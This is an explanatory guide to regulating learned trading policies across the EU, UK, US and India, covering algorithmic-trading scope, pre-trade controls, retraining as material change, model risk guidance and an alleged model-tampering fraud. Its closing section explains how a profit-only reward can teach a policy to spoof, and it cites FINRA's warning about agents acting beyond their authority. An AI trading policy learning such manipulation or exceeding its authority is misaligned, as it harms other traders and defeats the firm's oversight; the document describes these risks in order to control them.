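In the EU, a trade counts as algorithmic if a computer sets the size of the order, even if a person approves it first. The firm then has to follow RTS 6, the technical standard for algorithmic trading, and the UK has its own version. US rules put most of the duty on the broker that connects to the exchange. India has a separate category for algorithms whose logic the user can't see. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with hand-written algorithms in mind, so it isn't always clear how they apply to a learned policy.

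### When is trading algorithmic?

MiFID II, the EU directive on investment firms and trading venues, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with "limited or no human intervention". The parameters ESMA lists are whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. National supervisors had applied the rules differently, so ESMA published a briefing in February 2026 to encourage them to apply the rules more consistently.

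Trading counts as algorithmic even if an algorithm sets only one order parameter. The earlier toy rule, size = η − 0.2c, therefore qualifies even if a trader chooses the share, the price and the time. It qualifies whether training or a person set the 0.2. A fixed sizing rule that uses a learned forecast also qualifies, because the code that turns the forecast into a size is an algorithm.

ESMA reads the definition of algorithmic trading as covering any order for which a computer determines at least one parameter. It therefore rejects some firms' argument that their trading isn't algorithmic because a trader authorises every order.

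| Arrangement | Algorithmic on ESMA's reading? |
|---|---|
| A policy sets the size and a trader approves each order | Yes |
| Software splits a trader's order for 6,000 shares | Yes |
| A router chooses only the venue | No |
| A router moves the unfilled part between venues as prices change | Yes |
| Software points out an opportunity, and a trader sets and places the whole order by hand | No |
| A screen suggests 6,000 shares and a trader types in 6,000 | Unclear |

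The last case is difficult because ESMA excludes software that only informs a trader of an opportunity, but includes machine-learning strategies that influence the choice of parameters without executing anything. A firm could log how often its traders change the suggested size. If they accept 199 suggestions out of 200, the firm would have difficulty arguing that people are setting the size.

ESMA's reading is broad, and a court might give more weight than ESMA does to the words "limited or no human intervention". A trader who works out a size independently and changes a third of the policy's orders has arguably intervened in more than a limited way. But a firm that relies on that argument risks having none of the required controls if the argument fails.

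The firm also has to decide what counts as one strategy, because it must test each strategy before use. A network that trades 500 stocks on ten venues could count as one strategy or as 5,000, one for each stock on each venue. ESMA has seen firms define strategies too broadly and too narrowly. It defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and produces observable trading behaviour. If one network both executes client orders and makes markets, the firm should probably treat it as two strategies.

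### Which firms and trades fall outside?

MiFID II covers financial instruments such as shares, bonds and derivatives. It doesn't cover spot currency trades or bitcoin itself, so RTS 6 doesn't apply when a bank uses a learned policy for spot currency orders. Banks are within scope when they provide investment services, and so are some otherwise exempt firms that are members of a trading venue.

A firm with direct electronic access through a broker sends orders straight to the venue under the broker's trading code. The broker must apply pre-trade controls that are separate from the client's and whose settings only the broker may change. If the client is also an EU investment firm, it has its own RTS 6 duties; otherwise, the broker alone is responsible for compliance.

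Many asset managers lack direct access and give their orders to a broker's desk or execution algorithm. When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. Both firms must comply if both are investment firms trading algorithmically, but if only one is an investment firm, that firm is responsible.

This can leave responsibility with a broker that has never seen the policy. Some fund management companies, for example, are regulated under fund law instead of as investment firms. If one uses a learned policy to decide to trade a total of 60,000 shares, the broker can check the order but can't test the model. ESMA wants contracts to specify who does the testing, monitoring and record-keeping, which works only if the broker has enough bargaining power to insist on those terms.

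A firm outside RTS 6 still needs some protection against mistaken orders. ESMA bases this requirement on investment firms' general duties to manage risk and keep their services running. Its examples are price collars, size limits and warnings about stale data. It also encourages firms that trade entirely by hand to consider the full set of RTS 6 controls.

### What RTS 6 requires

**Compliance staff.** Article 2 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's trading algorithms and to be in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. They must also, at all times, either have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does. ESMA goes further than the article, which doesn't mention explainability, by expecting firms to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A compliance officer might understand a neural network's inputs,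 limits and usual behaviour in general terms without being able to explain one particular order.

**Annual self-assessment.** Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a yearly review of the firm's algorithms, strategies, governance and continuity plans. The risk function writes the report, internal audit reviews it if there is one, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects the report to give a conclusion on each article of RTS 6. ESMA also wants supervisors to check how the assessment deals with AI. A firm with a learned policy could include its replay results, the fidelity of its surrogate rules and the number of times each limit blocked an order.

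**Pre-trade controls.** Article 15 requires the price, size, message and execution limits described earlier. A firm needs all of them for each instrument it trades algorithmically, and has to justify any omission in its self-assessment. Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together, and the firm can't rely on the venue's checks alone. ESMA says firms should consider trading signals from technologies including reinforcement learning when designing these controls. It also expects firms to count how often each control triggers.

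The value and volume limits must cover the parent order as well as the child orders. The cumulative check on child orders can catch a loop like Knight Capital's, but not a parent order that was wrong from the start.

**Live monitoring.** Under Article 16, the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor trading live. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and doubts that an IT department has the authority to challenge them. A data science team that built the policy would have similar difficulty showing that it is independent.

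MiFID II requires firms to keep records that let a supervisor check compliance. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also keep order records in a set format for five years. The format has fields for the order and for the person or algorithm responsible, but none for the model's inputs. A firm could therefore fill in every field and still be unable to rerun the model's decision.

**Outsourcing.** Under Article 4, a firm that buys or outsources trading software remains fully responsible for it, and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet its duties. Where the firm can't carry out a technical requirement itself, ESMA allows it to obtain a contractual commitment from the provider, but the firm still answers to the supervisor if the provider breaks that commitment. Someone inside the firm must also help calibrate its limits, even if it outsources risk management to another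 company in the same group.

### How much of this is binding?

RTS 6 is an EU regulation and binds firms directly, while MiFID II binds them through national law. ESMA's briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so nearly everything ESMA writes about AI in trading is interpretation.

The law firm CMS still advises firms to treat the briefing as a statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA encourages national authorities to use it in authorisations, reviews and inspections. A supervisor couldn't penalise a firm for breaching the briefing, but it could decide that compliance staff who can't explain a learned policy lack the understanding Article 2 requires. Article 2 is binding, so the firm would then have to defend its own reading of it.

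The briefing also draws on a review of firms' pre-trade controls that ESMA and national supervisors carried out in 2024. The review was a response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which a mistaken Citigroup basket order had set off. The supervisors found that most firms had controls, but that calibration and governance varied and were not always robust.

### Why trading is not high-risk under the EU AI Act

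The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's third annex. In finance, these uses include assessing an individual's creditworthiness and pricing an individual's life or health insurance, which directly affect that person's access to a service. Deciding how many shares to buy has no such direct effect and isn't on the list, however much money a mistake could cost.

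ESMA confirmed in February 2026 that AI-based algorithmic trading was outside the high-risk category, but noted that the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year. The European Commission's amendments, proposed in November 2025, would mainly change the timing of the high-risk duties and would not add trading. A firm should check the list at each annual self-assessment, because adding trading would bring new requirements, such as a conformity assessment before use.

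The AI Act places a lighter duty on systems that interact directly with people. For example, clients who type instructions into a chatbot must be told that they are dealing with AI. This duty does not apply to a sizing policy that exchanges data only with other software. For most learned trading policies, the AI Act therefore adds far less to a firm's obligations than RTS 6 does.

### The UK: the same standard, with named managers

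The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA Handbook's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6* lists the UK version as part of UK law. ESMA's briefing has no formal status in the UK. The FCA adds its own conduct rules in MAR 7A of its Handbook.

The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms also covered their RTS 6 self-assessments. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, some were comprehensive, but others were out of date or omitted areas such as IT outsourcing and staff training. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* describes firms that mostly understood their obligations but varied widely in how they met them. A self-assessment that omits outsourcing would contain no analysis of a vendor's learned policy, which it is meant to cover.

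The FCA doesn't plan to write rules specifically for AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). It relies on existing rules, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm. Regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

Firms do not have to give any senior manager a dedicated AI role. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations and chief risk functions, but doubts that other managers could escape responsibility by pointing to them. The executive in charge of the trading desk would also be an obvious person to question about a sizing policy.

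What counts as a reasonable step is less clear when the tool behaves unexpectedly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a customer-service AI after good tests and a warning that it may sometimes fail. In 95% of cases the AI reaches the same result as before, much faster, but in the other 5% it does serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but calls the question arguable.

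A manager responsible for a trading policy has somewhat more guidance, because RTS 6 sets out tests, limits and monitoring in detail. Following it wouldn't guarantee a defence, but a manager who skipped one of those controls would struggle to show that the remaining steps were reasonable. The regime may also change, as the FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for wholesale markets includes a review with the Treasury and the PRA that aims to halve the regime's regulatory burden.

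### What the FCA's AI examples add

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and what it expects of senior managers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing programmes.

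The examples concentrate on the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the Latham & Watkins article *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026). O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that they also include a warning about relying too heavily on AI providers. That warning matters to any firm that uses a vendor's policy. The material on vulnerable customers has little to do with a policy that executes institutional orders.

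David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He is partly right, because examples don't tell a manager how to separate reasonable from unreasonable. But trading firms already have RTS 6, so they need that distinction less than firms such as insurers do.

A month later the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop or deploy AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. A firm is therefore responsible for its sizing policy whether or not the policy counts as an agent.

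Figures in the FCA's priorities report may explain why it keeps raising the subject of vendors. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 34% said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they understood it only partly, especially when a third party supplied the model. A third of AI uses were third-party products. In wholesale markets, firms reported 170 operational incidents in 2025, and third-party failures were the root cause of 26% of them. Neither set of figures measures how well firms understand their trading models, because the survey covers every kind of AI use and the other figures only count incidents.

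### The US: the broker controls access

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, applies to brokers and dealers that trade on an exchange or alternative trading system or give customers access to one. They must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside appropriate price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The rule covers securities, while US futures trading has separate rules.

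These controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't substitute its own checks or a vendor's. There is a narrow exception: the broker may assign certain regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is a registered broker-dealer. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Rule 15c3-5 applies to an order for 60,000 shares in the same way whether a person, a formula or a neural network set the size. That makes the rule easy to apply to learned policies, but it also lets a firm comply without knowing why its policy set that size.

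The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, covers more of the development process. Its Rule 3110 requires brokers to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. In a 2015 notice on algorithmic trading, FINRA recommended practices for risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. People at a broker who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares must also register with FINRA. For a learned policy, that probably includes whoever chooses the reward function, although the requirement predates most use of RL in trading.

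In 2024 FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that long chains of steps can make their actions hard to trace. It also warned about badly designed reward functions, a risk that applies directly to RL trading policies. FINRA suggests human oversight, limits on what an agent may do and tracking of its actions, but the report creates no new legal duties.

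### India: a separate class for undisclosed logic

In its February 2025 circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) calls an algorithm a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and replicable, and a "black box" if the user doesn't know the logic and can't replicate it. SEBI set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for the framework to apply to all brokers.

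A provider of black-box algorithms must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider has to register the algorithm again. Exchanges also tag algorithmic orders with an identifier so they can trace them.

It isn't obvious which class a learned policy belongs to. If a vendor published every weight in its network, users could replicate each order exactly but still not understand the logic. If it published surrogate rules instead, users could read them but couldn't reproduce every order. Most vendors would publish neither the weights nor the code, which puts their policies in the black-box class.

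The circular protects retail investors, so it wouldn't govern an institutional asset manager's vendor. Another, broader SEBI amendment from February 2025 makes any firm SEBI regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools it uses, including those it buys.

### A vendor's policy, an asset manager and a broker

Suppose an asset manager rents a sizing policy from a software vendor and sends the resulting orders to a broker. One unit of the policy's output stands for 10,000 shares, so an output of 0.6 means 6,000 shares. The vendor then changes the unit to 1,000 shares, and the policy outputs 6.0 for the same order. The manager's software still multiplies by 10,000, so the order becomes 60,000 shares. At $50 a share, that is $3 million instead of $300,000.

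A trader at the asset manager approves the order. The broker's algorithm splits it into twelve child orders of 5,000 shares, and their total matches the parent. The order passes all the broker's checks, including a limit of 100,000 shares on parent orders, which is sensible for a broker with many large clients. A limit of 15,000 shares at the asset manager, based on the usual size of its own orders, would have blocked the order.

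| Firm | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Answers to the manager under their contract; has no RTS 6 duties of its own unless it is an investment firm | Answers to the manager under their contract |
| Asset manager | Fully responsible under RTS 6 if it is an investment firm; otherwise has duties under fund law | Owes its clients a duty of care as an investment adviser, but Rule 15c3-5 doesn't apply to it |
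| Broker | Responsible for its own algorithm and controls, and for RTS 6 as a whole if it is the only investment firm | Responsible for market access controls under Rule 15c3-5 |

The UK position is close to the one in the EU column, except that the FCA could also ask which senior manager was responsible for the policy. The trader's approval wouldn't exempt the order from the EU rules or shift responsibility to the vendor. But a mistaken order isn't automatically a breach. A supervisor would ask whether the manager had tested the connection to the vendor, set a suitable limit and given the trader enough information to notice the error.

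If the manager sells the 54,000 unwanted shares for 20 cents less per share than it paid, the loss is $10,800. Its clients would normally expect the manager to cover that. Whether the manager can recover the money from the vendor depends on their contract, and a clause requiring notice before any change to the output format would help a great deal.

To find out why the order was for 60,000 shares, an investigator would need records from all three firms:

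| Question | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| What information did the policy have? | The inputs and the holding, exactly as received | Vendor |
| Which version made the decision? | A version number attached to each output | Vendor |
| What did it choose? | The raw output with its unit, and the size after conversion | Vendor and manager |
| Who approved the order? | The name, the time and what the screen showed | Manager |
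| Which checks did it pass? | Each limit then in force, and the result | Manager and broker |
| What reached the market? | The parent order, child orders and fills | Broker |

Each firm's log would look correct on its own. The vendor's policy chose 6.0 units of 1,000 shares, the manager's software converted 6.0 with the formula it had always used, and the broker executed the order it received. Someone can find the mistake only by comparing the vendor's unit with the manager's conversion, so the record has to include the unit.

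These records explain the extra zero, but not why the policy chose 6,000 shares. To find that out, the manager would need the replay rights discussed earlier. ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to let a firm review the provider's data, test documents and records, but it doesn't mention a right to rerun a decision, so the manager has to negotiate one. The manager should also receive the inputs with every order, because the vendor may have deleted its logs by the time anyone investigates.

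## When does retraining require new testing and approval?

In the EU, a firm must retest a trading algorithm after a material change, and retraining can count as one. No regulator has set how large a change makes retraining material, so each firm needs its own thresholds that it can defend. US guidance for banks is looser and doesn't apply to most trading firms. The evidence in this section comes from supervisory documents and one fraud case, and the two worked examples of retraining are only illustrations.

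### Fifty-two releases a year

Procedures for testing trading software usually assume that developers finish a version, testers run it, someone approves it, and it stays unchanged until the next release. A policy that retrains every week goes through this process 52 times a year. One that updates every five minutes of the US trading day changes 78 times a day, or about 19,500 times a year, which is too often for anyone to approve each update.

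Results also arrive too slowly. Suppose the difference in shortfall between the old and new versions on the same orders is as noisy as in the earlier comparison with a simple policy. Detecting a deterioration of 1 basis point then takes about 560 orders. A desk with 40 orders a day needs almost three weeks to collect that many, and by then weekly retraining has replaced the new version twice.

Some firms made a similar objection when the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, consulted on model risk (*PS6/23*, 2023). They argued that rerunning performance tests for every automatic recalibration would take too much computing, and gave algorithmic trading as an example. The supervisor replied that it expects firms to manage the risk of many small recalibrations adding up to a material, untested change.

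The objection is fair for performance tests that need a market simulation. It is weaker for replay tests, because a small network can usually process 2,000 recorded situations in seconds. A firm could run the replay test on every update and the slower tests overnight.

### What ESMA counts as a material change

ESMA counts a modification as a material change if it "may alter" how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. The firm has to timestamp, approve and record each material change. Under a literal reading of "may", almost every retraining is a material change.

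ESMA's list of examples is less strict. It names kinds of change after which it would be good practice to *consider* retesting, including retraining a machine-learning component, new order-splitting logic, a new venue, a different alert threshold and a replacement data feed. A firm could therefore argue that it only has to consider a new test after retraining, but that argument would look weak after an incident if the firm had no record of considering one.

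A workable middle course is to compare every retrained version with the approved one and scale further testing to the size of the difference. This fits ESMA's view that testing should be proportionate to the complexity of the trading. It also addresses part of ESMA's warning about small recalibrations that accumulate, a warning that repeats the UK supervisor's 2023 wording almost exactly.

Some changes should go to full testing whatever the comparison shows. If the firm adds an instrument, its library of recorded situations contains no cases from that market. If someone raises the position limit, the policy's raw output stays the same, so replaying that output shows no difference. A new reward function also needs full testing, because it changes the objective of every later retraining.

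### One retraining that passes and one that fails

Both illustrations start from the toy rule, size = η − 0.2c, where one unit is 10,000 shares. The firm replays 2,000 situations through the approved and retrained versions and compares the sizes they produce before the limit applies. Signals have a standard deviation of 0.5, and costs have a standard deviation of 1.

Retraining A raises the policy's sensitivity to cost from 0.20 to 0.23 everywhere. Retraining B leaves it at 0.20, except that the policy ignores cost when it is above 2. Retraining B could have this effect if the training data covered six quiet months with hardly any costs that high.

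| Measure | Threshold | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change in an order | 400 shares | 240 | 110 |
| Orders that change direction | 2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Change in the 99th-percentile order size | 5% either way | +2% | −1% |
| Change exceeded in only 1% of situations | 1,500 shares | 770 | 4,650 |
| Average change when cost is above 2 | 1,000 shares | 710 | 4,750 |

A passes every test. An approver signs, the firm keeps the results, and the new version goes live without a full revalidation.

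B passes the first three tests by a wider margin than A but fails the last two badly. In almost 98% of situations it places the same order as the approved version. Its size distribution looks normal because its orders are ordinary sizes, but it places some of them at the wrong times. With a signal of 0.6 and a cost of 2.5, the approved version buys 1,000 shares and B buys 6,000. On a desk with 40 orders a day, costs that high occur about once a day on average, and in real markets they would cluster on the worst days. The firm should reject B and retrain with some high-cost days in the data.

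Only about 45 of the 2,000 situations have a cost above 2, so a random library of 300 would contain about seven of them. The firm should score these rare cases separately, as in the last row.

The thresholds are invented for this desk, where 1,500 shares is a tenth of the position limit. One way to check whether thresholds are realistic is to train the policy several times on the same data with different random starting points. If changing the starting point alone moves the average order by 500 shares, the retrained policy will exceed a threshold of 400 nearly every week, and people will soon raise the threshold. They should instead examine why training on the same data gives a different policy each time.

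### What US banks are now told

The main US reference from 2011 was the guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that uses no such theory. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that this definition is narrower than the 2011 one, which didn't require complexity and also covered mathematical theories.

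A sizing policy seems to fall within the guidance's definition, although a bank might argue that an order for 6,000 shares is a decision and not an estimate. Many RL policies choose a size by estimating the future reward from each alternative, and the guidance expressly covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, they can start earlier, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. Validators look at the design and compare outputs with real outcomes. When a model's theory is hard to examine, the guidance allows interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical checks, which suits a neural network. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance sets no interval.

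An annual review of a policy that retrains weekly would have examined only one version in 52 anyway. A bigger gap is that SR 26-2 doesn't define a material change. It lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when to validate, but the bank has to decide which changes are material.

**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. **Effective challenge** is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to get it fixed. A validator who can show that retraining B ignores high costs but can't stop its release lacks the standing to provide effective challenge.

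The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets, but a smaller bank with many complex models may also find it relevant. The $30 billion threshold is therefore not a legal boundary. It refers to the whole bank's assets, so a small trading desk inside a large bank is above it.

None of this is enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, but supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips validation and loses nothing may therefore face no criticism, but the Federal Reserve's statement is unlikely to protect a bank that suffers a large loss from an untested version.

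### Is a sizing policy "agentic"?

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", without defining either term. A policy that sizes orders isn't generative in the usual sense, but whether it is agentic is debatable.

One reason to call a learned trading policy agentic is that RL researchers have always called the learner an agent. It observes a situation, chooses an action and pursues a reward over many steps. On many desks, its orders also go to the gateway without anyone approving them, so the policy is agentic if the word means acting without waiting for a person.

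But the same would be true of a hand-written algorithm that splits an order over the day, and nobody calls that novel. Agentic AI now usually means a system that plans, picks its own tools and breaks a broad instruction into tasks. A sizing policy returns one number from a fixed range, for a decision that someone else has defined. RL was also used in live execution years before 2026, so the agencies' stated reason for the exclusion doesn't fit it well.

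The second argument is stronger for a frozen policy that only sets size. It weakens as the policy gains freedom, for instance to choose which shares to trade, call other models or rewrite its own parameters. If a language model uses a sizing policy as one of its tools, the bank could treat the policy as covered and the system around it as excluded.

A bank gains little from winning this argument, because the guidance leaves excluded tools to the bank's general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Later in the year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the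 US administration's name for AI. The framework covers agentic systems and market activities, and extends model risk management. It is sensible to record the classification with its reasons and run the same tests whatever the classification.

SR 26-2 applies to banking organisations, so it doesn't cover hedge funds, independent asset managers, firms that trade only their own money, or brokers outside a banking group. A broker that belongs to a large bank may still be covered through the group's policies. The other firms can use its methods, but their obligations come from securities law, market access rules and their duties to clients.

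### The UK asks more of fewer firms

The UK counterpart is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and certain large investment firms, but only if they have approval to calculate regulatory capital with their own models. A bank with approval for its mortgage models should therefore apply the principles to its trading policies as well. The principles are optional for a bank without such approval, even if it has a larger trading desk.

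| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| What a model produces | Quantitative estimates | Any output, quantitative or qualitative |
| Complex rule-based algorithms | Outside, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | The firm should consider applying relevant parts |
| Changes | Affect the timing of validation | The firm sets criteria for materiality and tests material changes |
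| Validators | Independent enough to stay objective | Separate reporting lines from developers and owners |
| Accountability | Clear roles | A named senior manager |

An order size fits the UK definition whether or not it counts as an estimate. The supervisor also gives electronic trading systems as an example of systems that may count as models because they have many interdependent parts, so the toy rule could fall under the principles even if a person wrote all of it.

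SS1/23 is much more specific about retraining than the US text. It mentions models that recalibrate themselves and expects tests when their changes become material over time. The firm should compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. For a sizing policy, that means estimating what each version's orders would have cost, which involves uncertainty about market impact. The comparison also needs orders that neither version was trained on. Last week's orders would not be a fair test of a version retrained last night, because its training data already includes last week's market.

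### Two Sigma and the changes nobody approved

People also change live models without retraining them. Two Sigma, a US investment manager, trades on the forecasts of many models. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, who built models at Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 of the firm's models between November 2021 and August 2023.

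According to the complaint, Wu told the firm that these models produced unique forecasts, when the changes had made them largely copy forecasts from other Two Sigma models. Wu allegedly received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. The firm traded securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it hadn't intended, and certain clients suffered at least $165 million in harm, which the firm repaid. Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day in September 2025.

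The SEC had already settled with Two Sigma itself that January. Its order found that staff had recognised vulnerabilities in the firm's models by March 2019, but that the firm didn't address them until August 2023. Two Sigma paid $90 million in civil penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

A model that starts to copy another model's forecasts can hurt the firm even if those forecasts are good. Suppose ten models each have a 10% weight in the firm's decisions. If one copies another, the copied forecast counts for 20%, and the firm has one fewer separate forecast than it thinks. Both models may still predict well, so testing each model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

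Several controls would probably have caught changes like these:

- **Write access.** The person who builds a model can't alter its live parameters. A release program does that, and only after somebody else approves.
- **A fingerprint check at loading.** The trading system computes a fingerprint of the parameters and settings, and refuses to start if it differs from the approved one. A firm that fingerprints only its code would miss a changed parameter.
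- **Daily replay.** The same recorded inputs should give the same forecasts as yesterday, whoever made the change.
- **Correlation between models.** If two forecasts had a correlation of 0.3 at approval and now have one of 0.95, somebody should ask why.

The first control prevents the change. The others would reveal it within days, whereas the alleged scheme lasted 21 months. They work only if the builder cannot alter the register of approved fingerprints or the replay results.

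Routine retraining weakens access controls. A developer who can't change live parameters could still hide a change in next week's retraining, and the approver would sign because a new fingerprint is expected after retraining. A validator therefore needs to select some retrainings without notice, rerun them from the stored data and code, and check that each result behaves like the version submitted.

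### A record somebody can use

The record for each version has to let a stranger find out what changed, who allowed it and how to undo it. This invented entry is for the toy policy after retraining A:

| Item | Entry for version 21 |
|---|---|
| Data | Orders, prices and costs from 1 June to 27 November 2026, with the file's fingerprint |
| Code | Exact version of the training and trading code, and of every outside software library |
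| Reward | The formula and its weights; unchanged since version 17 |
| Parameters | The stored file and its fingerprint, the random seed, the position limit, and the unit of 10,000 shares |
| Test results | All replay measures against version 20, and against version 17, the last to have a full test |
| Approver | Name, time and reason; took no part in building the version |
| Release | The time at which each server loaded it |
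| Rollback | Version 20, or version 17 if 20 has the same fault; last rehearsal 20 November |

There are two rollback versions because a fault that grew over several retrainings will also be in last week's version. Returning to version 17 changes the live system too, so it needs its own entry.

The Prudential Regulation Authority wants documentation that would let an outside expert replicate a model's parameters and results. Retraining a neural network may not reproduce its parameters exactly, even with the same data and seed, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences this causes grow during training. The firm should therefore save the parameters and judge a retrained copy by comparing its orders with the original's. A network with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, so storing all 19,500 versions from a year of five-minute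 updates would need only 78 gigabytes.

Half of these entries may be blank for a vendor's policy. The UK supervisor accepts that vendors won't disclose everything and asks for enough detail to validate the firm's own use of the model. The firm can still record its own settings and the results of any replay the vendor allows.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A firm can also approve a range of changes before they happen. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change that the provider specified at the initial assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise similar plans for medical devices that use AI. But trading isn't a high-risk use under the Act, and ESMA's description of a material change has no exception for changes specified in advance, so a trading firm would have to rely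 on its own judgment that changes inside the range are immaterial.

Under such a plan, validators approve the retraining procedure as well as the latest policy it produced. They fix the data sources, the reward and the replay thresholds, and set an expiry date for the approval. They also test the procedure by feeding it corrupted prices or a training sample with no expensive days, and check whether the thresholds reject the result. Any version within the approved range can then go live automatically, and people review the rest.

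This lets people spend their time on the few retrainings that need it. Slow approval also has a drawback, because a firm that takes six weeks to approve each version keeps trading on an old one while it waits.

The main objection is that small changes can accumulate. Suppose every weekly retraining raises the toy policy's sensitivity to cost by 0.03. Each retraining changes the average order by about 240 shares, which is small enough to pass. After ten weeks the sensitivity is 0.50, and the average order differs by 2,400 shares from that of the last fully tested version, the approved policy, which averaged about 4,300 shares.

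The steps can add up to a large change even if they go in different directions. If each weekly step is equally likely to raise or lower the sensitivity by 0.03, the typical change after a year is 0.03 × √52, or about 0.22, which is more than the original sensitivity of 0.20.

A second comparison, with the last fully tested version, catches small changes that add up. If the firm allows an average change of 800 shares from that version, the first three upward steps pass, with a total change of 720 shares, and the fourth fails at 960. The comparison also stops a developer from getting a large change through by splitting it into several small ones.

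After a year of real market change, however, a good policy may need to differ from the reference version by more than 800 shares, and the desk will press for a newer reference. The reference should be replaced only after a full test, because if a quick review is enough, changes can start accumulating again from the new reference.

A range also covers only what the firm measures. The data feed, the execution software and the limits can all change during the same months, each within its own tolerance. The firm should therefore run the whole path from raw data to final order twice, once as it was for the reference version and once as it is now, and compare the results.

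For a policy that learns while it trades, the same checks can screen each update before it goes live. The learner generates new parameters every five minutes, a separate program replays the library, and the live policy changes only if both comparisons pass. If either fails, trading continues on the last version that passed, and a person finds out why before the learner can submit another update.

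## Can a policy obey every limit and still abuse the market?

A trading policy can pass every check on price, size and position and still mislead other traders or weaken competition. Pre-trade controls check one order or one running total, while abuse usually depends on how several orders work together or how they affect the price. The evidence that policies can learn such conduct comes from simulations, mostly with two traders. The legal rules that apply were written with people and hand-written programs in mind.

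### How profit alone can reward abuse

Spoofing means placing orders while planning to cancel them before they trade, so that others misjudge supply or demand. Price manipulation is a broader term for any trading that pushes a price to an artificial level. Tacit collusion means that competitors hold back from competing without agreeing to do so.

Suppose a policy is rewarded only for profit. It has 6,000 shares to sell in a simulator where a large bid tends to attract other buyers and raise the price by a cent. Placing such a bid and then cancelling it adds about $60 to the reward. Cancelling is free, so training makes the pattern more common. The policy gets the same reward for this $60 as for $60 earned with a good forecast.

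A policy can learn to spoof by trial and error only if the simulated traders react to its orders, so training on recorded prices wouldn't teach it to. A policy that sets order size and leaves placement and cancellation to other software also can't spoof on its own.

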